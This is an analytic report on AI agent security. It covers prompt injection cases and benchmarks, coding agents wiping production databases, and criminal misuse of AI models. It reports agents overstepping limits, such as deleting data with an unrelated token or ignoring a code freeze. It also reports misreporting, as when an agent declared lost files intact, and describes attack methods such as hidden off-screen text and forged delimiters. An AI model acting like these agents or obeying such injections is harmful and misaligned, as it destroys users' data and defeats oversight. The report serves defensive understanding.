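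These searches show that attackers are trying to redirect agents, but the pages they found may never have fooled one. The security company Zscaler described a specific case, which Mascellino (2026) reported on 6 July in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a live website claimed to offer a library for the programming language Python and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Text positioned off the screen, where an agent would see it but a person would not, gave steps for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee small to stay within agents' spending limits.

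Zscaler then gave an agent a browser and a payment tool in an isolated environment and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The case confirms that someone outside a laboratory built a site that can trick agents into paying, but there is no confirmation that it tricked any customer's agent.

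### How researchers measure resistance

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard early test. It gives an agent simulated office tools and ordinary jobs, and puts an attacker's text into something the agent reads while working. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's job and whether it also did what the attacker wanted. Both checks are needed because an agent could avoid attacks sent by email by ignoring all its email, but it would then be useless to the user. Because the standard attacks are a fixed set, a developer can build a defence that stops them but few others.

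Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading the reported results for a defence can be. They attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden answers, with methods adapted to each. An automated attacker proposed a text, observed the defended system's response, and used it to write a better text. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve, although the rates originally published for the majority were near zero.

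Two of the defences relied on wording, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One that evaded a detector presented deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting.

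Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The study's attackers had advantages that a stranger with an email account would lack, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, the confidence score after each attempt. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker than of how often ordinary fraudsters would get through.

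### Success rates in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. VentureBeat compared their disclosures in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is unusually detailed, giving both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

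Anthropic tested the model with and without added safeguards. "Probes" inspect what a tool returns and flag suspected injections before the model acts on them. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The figures below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
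|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Web browsing | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The rows are not directly comparable. In the coding tests, for example, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, whereas in the screen tests it worked directly on the test cases. The setting also made a large difference to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test without added safeguards. When it controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and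 57.1% with them.

Developers have less control over attacks that come from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with co-authors from several AI developers and from US and UK government testing bodies. Gray Swan and its partners built a benchmark on this work, with 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the benchmark that had worked well across different models. Without added safeguards, an attacker had an estimated 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol through that model's public service, with whatever safeguards the service included, and the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

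OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on, in the same three kinds of setting. This is four times the rate for Opus 5, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's comes from a later set of 1,810 attacks. Those attacks may be harder to resist, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's test. Both sets consist of recorded attacks, so neither result shows how a model would fare against people refining their attacks on it.

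### Why a low rate can still matter

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success, and an attacker makes k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1% and k is 100, the result is about 63%. An attacker who sends the invoice agent a hundred different emails would therefore more likely than not succeed at least once, even though each email has a 99% chance of failing. One success may be enough if it redirects a large payment.

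The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. Real results differ a lot from this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred.

Part of the reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the screen-control test of Opus 5, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If the scenarios had been equally easy to attack, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them. A company whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario would be much less safe than the average suggests,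 and other companies would be safer.

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves his chances, as Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did. A company can reverse that effect by noticing the first few attempts and blocking the sender. Anthropic notes that its own tests gave attackers many tries and let them practise on the exact scenarios, whereas most real attackers know less about their target and may give themselves away by trying repeatedly.

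If a thousand companies use the same model with similar tools, an email that fools one company's agent may well fool hundreds. The attacker can also test the email on his own copy of the agent first. The average number of victims might be the same as if each company's risk were independent, but the losses would come all at once.

The browser test recorded no successes in 1,290 attempts, but this doesn't rule out repeated attacks eventually succeeding. If the true success rate were 0.23%, 1,290 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. At the same success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

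### Permanent flaw or manageable risk?

Willison doubts that filters can solve the problem. Vendors may advertise that a product catches 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which describes Anthropic's browser result as a possible turning point.

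Resistance to these attacks has improved, at least in developers' own tests. In the browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, compared with 3.70% against Opus 5. Safeguards made a bigger difference for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and none in auto mode. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, with 100 attempts per environment, better safeguards alone reduced the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9%.

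Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat two layers, one checking what comes in and the other what goes out. The design is sensible, but the layers may not fail independently, because a text that makes a payment look routine could deceive both. Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors did not solve the problem, though they tested an earlier generation. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still describes adaptive testing of defences for web agents as limited in scope. The results of the developer's own test, with ten attempts per scenario, are encouraging, but they do not show how auto mode would hold up against people who had studied it for months.

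A newer kind of attack strengthens the pessimists' case because it contains no instruction to filter out. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports on research from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft. The attacker plants false information, which the agent relies on while carrying out the user's task. In one demonstration, a product review copied the identifier of a real button on the page, and an agent trying to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now" instead. In another, a comment on a software project appeared to come from its maintainer, so a coding agent asked to apply the maintainer's fix proposed running the attacker's command.

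In these attacks, the researchers imitated the punctuation that separates one piece of data from another. A conventional program reads such punctuation by strict rules, but the models often accepted even incorrect characters. The attacks worked on released products, including Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex, though some needed the user to approve a step. Approval offered limited protection because the browser agent asked to click an element without identifying it, and the coding agents explained their plans using the false facts.

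Better formatting might fix the forged button, and designs that prevent outside text from influencing which actions an agent takes would stop many injected instructions. Neither would help the invoice agent check whether the bank account on an invoice belongs to the supplier. Human clerks also fall for false invoices, so some version of the problem seems permanent.

Whether the risk of redirection is manageable depends largely on how much damage one successful attack could do. If a shopping agent occasionally buys the wrong €5 item, refunds can cover the loss. But an agent that can pay €10,000 without approval gives outsiders a reason to keep trying to redirect it, and published tests do not yet justify relying on the model and its filters alone to stop them.

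## What goes wrong when agents run code with valid credentials?

An agent can do as much damage with its permissions when no attacker is involved as when one is. Many of the best-documented accidents involve coding agents, which write and run software, and operations agents, which manage the servers and databases that software needs.

### What a coding agent can reach

The invoice agent has a few tools, each made for one job. A coding agent usually has a shell, a program that runs whatever command it receives, so the agent can do nearly everything its user could do from the keyboard. It can delete any file the user can. It can change the repository, which stores the project's code and history, and start the build system, which tests new code and releases it to customers. If the machine also holds keys to the company's cloud account, the agent has ambient authority to create or destroy servers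 and databases.

If an agent guesses wrong about what a command will do, the host program may run the command before anyone notices the mistake. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agent accidents, describes a December 2025 case in which a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up the packages in an old repository. The agent ran a delete command that covered the user's whole home directory, including the Mac's store of saved passwords.

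Companies try to contain mistakes by testing changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system that no customer uses, before making them in production, the live system. From a shell, the two can look almost identical because they run the same programs and have tables with the same names. Sometimes only an address or an ID tells them apart. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data.

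### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch, roughly a login detail that didn't match what the service expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove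 web domains.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the operation name "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. The ID was a string of letters and digits that did not show which environment the volume belonged to. The volume held the production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data within days.

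### Whose failure was it?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane's project had written safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. Railway's API accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. It also let a token meant for domains delete a database, and Railway stored the backups in the volume they were supposed to protect. Crane writes little about his own company's part, except that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

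Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that Railway's API treated the request like any other with a valid token. He says Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that customers creating a token were not clearly told which kind to pick, so the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. He also concedes that the safeguards were inconsistent, because customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while one made through the API took effect at once. Tom's Hardware read the post as an admission that Railway was partly at fault.

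Crane and Abdelwahab may both be right about the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover anything, so the off-site copies did not help the rental firms that Saturday.

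Outside commentators divided the blame differently. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* stresses Railway's missing safeguards, while The Daily WTF treats the poorly supervised agent as one of several causes. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. That doesn't quite match Crane's account, in which the agent found a powerful token in a file, although leaving a token where an agent can read it has much the same effect.

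When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it admitted to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is poor evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, with the rules and probably the record of its commands in its input. A language model could produce a fitting apology from that material whatever had caused the action. A log can show that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not what the model had assumed about the volume. Whether the agent broke the rule it quoted is also less clear than the apology suggests, because that text forbids destructive commands in git, the program that manages code history, and the deletion was a request to Railway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production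 database in 9 seconds”* also advised readers to be skeptical of details supplied by the chatbot.

### Which safeguard would have helped?

A more cautious model would have reported the mismatch and waited, and that alone would have prevented the damage. But Crane could do little more to make the model act cautiously, since he was already paying for a flagship model and had given it written rules.

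Limiting where the token worked might not have prevented the deletion. Railway's project tokens can be limited to a single environment, and one limited to staging could not have touched production. But if Crane's token managed the live service's domains, it would have needed access to production, and could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Preventing that requires limits on which operations a token allows. Crane demands such limits, but Abdelwahab mentions them only for OAuth, which is meant for outside apps.

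A confirmation step has a similar weakness, because a program that can send a deletion request can usually send the confirmation too. Crane therefore wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person.

Had the 48-hour delay applied and everything else stayed the same, the agent would have made the same mistake, but Crane could have undone it. The model's mistake became an emergency because Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Whether a command can be undone depends largely on the system that receives it, since the same deletion was permanent through one Railway interface and reversible through another.

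Railway has since extended the delay to its API and to the backups, and Abdelwahab promised clearer labels for tokens. The delay can also cause confusion. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, assumed that deleting a volume had failed because it was still listed, and kept repeating the command (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). This was also a wrong belief about the environment, but it did much less harm.

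### Instructions that did not hold

Written rules had failed before Crane's did. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything. According to @IT, he told the agent eleven times to leave things alone. It still wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it treated recreating the tables as the cleanest fix. The agent evidently still had write access to the live database, so the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation.

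An instruction can also drop out of that text. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It began deleting emails anyway, and when she couldn't stop it from her phone, she ran to the computer hosting it.

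Yue says her instruction to wait was lost through context compaction, in which the host replaces older text with a shorter version when a long session fills the space available for the model's input. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that inbox probably never filled the space, so the test could not have revealed the fault. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

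### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that shows cloud customers their costs. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. They also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In both cases, the engineers made changes without approval from a second person, which Amazon would normally require.

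Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than intended. It stresses that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the report of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false", but the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying "in both instances, this was user error". The two statements are compatible if a second event happened but did not affect customers, as Amazon also told the newspaper, though "entirely false" would then be strong wording.

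The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to do so over what @IT describes as a minor bug. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, so a second person again checks the agent's access to the live system.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the tool only gave the advice and a person acted on it, so human involvement is of limited use when the human doesn't check.

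### How one mistake leads to the next

Users have continued to report similar accidents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs. The first ten went well, but the eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of his files, and 614 folders in that copy were links to folders he was working in. When the agent emptied the test copy, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 working files in addition to the roughly 7,300 files it was meant to remove, all in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's version history, which was on the same computer, and the developer had no remote copy.

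In this case, as at PocketOS, the agent acted on a mistaken understanding of the environment, it had far more access than the job required, and nobody could easily undo the command. Errors can also compound when an agent treats the result of an earlier mistake as fact in later steps. Agents are prone to this because a false report looks the same as a true one in the model's input.

CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes a chain of errors reported by a Windows user in October. He had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. It started several helper agents, one of which decided to delete temporary files left over from the analysis, but a faulty command deleted his personal files instead. He tried to stop the operation and received a message that it had stopped, but the deletion continued, lasting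 about 50 minutes in all. Claude Code then checked that folders such as Documents and Downloads still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although their contents were gone. He lost 116 GB of files, apart from some projects that he also kept online.

An agent's attempt to fix a problem can make it worse. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. The customer said the agent deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk in place of the data. A new database might clear the connection error, which would make the repair look successful. The complaint seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway's agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, though the post does not make clear whether the customer had approved them.

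Nearly all these accounts come from the people who lost the data, and some losses the press attributes to agents may have other causes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent erased a finished season of a television show in October. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", though neither side disputes that the backup failed.

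A working backup let William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recover files that Claude had deleted. In November he asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he came back to a message saying Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. The deletion had about as little to do with the task as the one at PocketOS. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he restored everything from earlier versions that Dropbox had kept.

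### Would a human engineer have done the same?

Amazon argued that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or through manual work. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but replied that an AI agent had made it.

People also make errors of this kind. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had destroyed a production database through the same API operation. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer deleted the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard, so at least one employee knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion.

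However, that customer was already working on the volumes and had good reason to delete one. The PocketOS agent started with a login problem in staging and ended up using a token from an unrelated file to delete a disk. An engineer who had to hunt for a token to fix a test system would probably have wondered why. Abdelwahab similarly writes that people know why they are running a command, whereas an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. He adds that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. His company has an interest in emphasising the agent's role, and his second claim is too general, since the agent that deleted the 48,218 files told the developer to stop and read its message, and Claude reported its own mistake to Baude.

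An agent's speed matters more before the deletion than during it, because a computer erases 468 files a second whoever gave the command. A person would have needed several minutes to find the token, look up the request format and type the request, which would have left time for doubts. An agent can go through the same steps in seconds. Slowness does not prevent harm by itself, though. The Windows user had most of an hour and still could not stop the deletion.

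The larger difference between engineers and agents may be whether anyone checks their work. The Financial Times' sources say engineers at Amazon normally needed a colleague's approval but went without it when they used the agents. Adding an approver may not help much. @IT reports an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one of the permission requests in a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 testers stopped it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests. Anthropic had a stake in the comparison because it was also testing its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the commands.

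Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, but the report gives no error rates with or without them. Even if the rates were equal, an agent could cause more damage because it can do much more in a day. For example, an engineer who makes five deletions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong will have an accident about once every eight years. An agent with the same error rate that makes 200 deletions a day will have one about every 50 working days.

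## How do people misuse agents and APIs they are entitled to use?

At PocketOS and Amazon, everyone involved wanted the agent to do useful work. People with harmful aims can also use agents, and they don't have to trick an agent that already takes their instructions. Some are customers of the model's provider, and others are employees whose company has given them an agent.

### What customers and employees can reach

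A customer who signs up with a model provider can use the model and any tools he connects to it, but his account doesn't give him access to anyone else's systems. To steal a company's data, he still needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a security flaw, and to defraud someone he has to persuade the victim to pay. He can, however, choose any target on the internet, run many agents at once and open a new account if he loses the first. His account is valid, but the provider's usage policy forbids these uses and his victims haven't consented to them.

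Employees already have access to their company's systems. A clerk who pays her cousin's false invoices doesn't need a stolen password, and an agent with a shared service account may let her reach more than her own login would. A salesman about to join a competitor could ask the agent to summarise every customer's prices and contract terms, which looks like preparation for a sales meeting. However, employees' access is largely limited to their employer's systems, and the employer knows who they are.

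The employer is also better placed than the model provider to notice misuse, because it can compare a request with the salesman's duties, provided the log records that he made it. The provider sees a business customer sending ordinary office work, and suspending the account could cut off the whole company. This may be why providers' public reports on misuse deal mainly with outside customers. Employers have little reason to publicise their own cases, so a shortage of published cases doesn't show that employee misuse is rare.

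### Why providers have trouble seeing misuse

A provider records its model's inputs and outputs, and which account paid for them. Chocron and colleagues point out that the provider does not see the agent's tools or what the agent does with them. The victim sees the harm but does not see which account was behind it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The two companies made the connection only after each had started its own investigation.

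A single request may reveal very little about whether someone is misusing an AI system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who identified himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, which are routine tasks in any purchasing department. But he was sourcing goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers, and concealing where they would end up.

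Users can also divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Anthropic found an Iranian user building phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller sessions. This is a version of the aggregation problem in which the user knows how the parts fit together but the provider has to guess.

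Even a request with an obvious purpose can be hard to judge. A tester hired by a bank looks for flaws in its systems much as a thief would, and the model cannot verify that the bank hired them. The same person may also attack a company and report flaws to it. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had broken into and extorted.

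Some arrangements hide even more from the provider. Resellers put many unrelated customers behind one account. Under "zero data retention", the provider agrees not to keep the content of requests. Attackers also steal customers' API keys, so the provider's records attribute their requests to the wrong customer. A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic tracked ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. He was not entitled to use them, but his traffic was mixed with that of legitimate customers.

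Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent to an account. An investigator places a "canary", such as an invented reference number, in a message the agent will read. The provider then searches its logs from a narrow period for that number. A careful criminal could strip out odd-looking strings, so the researchers also designed canaries from things the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The method requires a provider that keeps logs, so it would not trace an agent whose model runs on the criminal's own computers. Tracing also starts only after someone has noticed the harm.

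### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group had connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

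The operators chose the targets, and their software divided the work among several instances of Claude. Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected credentials, tested where they worked, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. A person had to give approval before Claude moved from mapping to attack or used stolen credentials to go further into a network, and also had to approve the final choice of data to take. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

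Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude, based on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second. It does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The human share was about 4% of the time, but it would be much larger if measured by decisions, since people picked the target and approved the attack. The 80–90% figure is therefore good evidence that a small team could run many intrusions at once, but weaker evidence that the agent could have run them without the team.

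Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the account when it appeared. Some doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than the researchers themselves could. Others objected that the report left out technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which defenders could have used to check the claims or search their own systems. The report also does not name the victims. Critics said the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic largely agrees, since it describes the tools as mostly open-source and says the novelty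 was in how the group coordinated them. The low success rate is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into.

### Extortion and fraud in 2026

Criminals had used Claude for extortion by then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* describes attacks on 17 organisations in one month of 2025, with some demands above $500,000. According to Anthropic, people still directed those operations closely.

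The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls Anthropic's September 2026 report the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report describes criminals who delegated more of their work to agents. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He also obtained over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Such operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking. They gave the agent a general goal and relied on its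 knowledge to work out the details.

In one fraud case, which involved no break-in, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three out of four profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, some 4,700 characters sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy more messages once they used up their allowance. The studio paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured anyone who had become suspicious.

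The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The studio used other companies' models to edit photos and suggest replies for its paid workers, so none of the providers saw the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Leads from other companies can help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

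Google's security staff also investigate break-ins at other companies, so Google sees a different part of the problem. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In February, the group had mainly described productivity gains in tasks such as reconnaissance and malware development. Google also reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

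### How much did the agents add?

Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company's earlier cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (quoted by WPTV). In a more alarming assessment in 2026, Anthropic argued that single operators ran campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. But it also found that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious ones.

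These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because cheaper labour can change which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an attack costs €10,000 in skilled work and has a one in ten chance of bringing in €50,000. The expected revenue is €5,000, so a criminal motivated by money won't attempt it. If agents cut the cost to €2,000, the same attack makes an average profit of €3,000 with the same chance of success. Small companies that were never worth a skilled attacker's time would then need better defences.

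It is uncertain whether costs have fallen that far. Anthropic defines "uplift" as the additional harm an attacker does with AI, beyond what they would have done without it. Measuring it would require a comparison with similar attackers who had no agent, and the cases don't include one. Anthropic instead judges uplift from the speed of the work, the number of victims and the skills the operator seemed to lack. This is reasonable evidence for the French-speaking activist, who alone attacked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. It is weaker evidence for the Russian espionage group in the same report, which targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers and presumably already had capable staff.

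The cases are also a selected sample. Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, which are not typical. Nobody can use them to calculate what share of accounts is malicious or how much abuse goes unnoticed. Providers also have an interest in publicising attacks they stopped. But Anthropic's report includes many failures of the company's safeguards, and the technical indicators for several cases let outsiders check more than they could in 2025.

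In the cases it reports, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's safeguards may explain this. But Mythos is not open to the public, and attackers who used either model carefully might not appear in the report.

### Wider access for vetted groups

A provider that cannot tell attackers from defenders has to decide how many legitimate users to obstruct. Suppose it has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and a filter that flags 95% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be malicious. Many of the others would probably belong to security workers, whose requests look most like an attacker's. Blocking every flagged account would weaken companies' defences, while a looser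 filter would miss more attackers.

Trusted-access programmes are meant to avoid this choice. The provider checks who users are and why they need a capability, gives approved groups wider access, and applies stricter filters to everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from the general public and put strong cyber safeguards on Fable, its top generally available model. Anthropic argues for vetting most explicitly in biology, where it concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent and that only trusted users should get the most advanced capabilities. The same reasoning applies to a request to find flaws in a bank's software.

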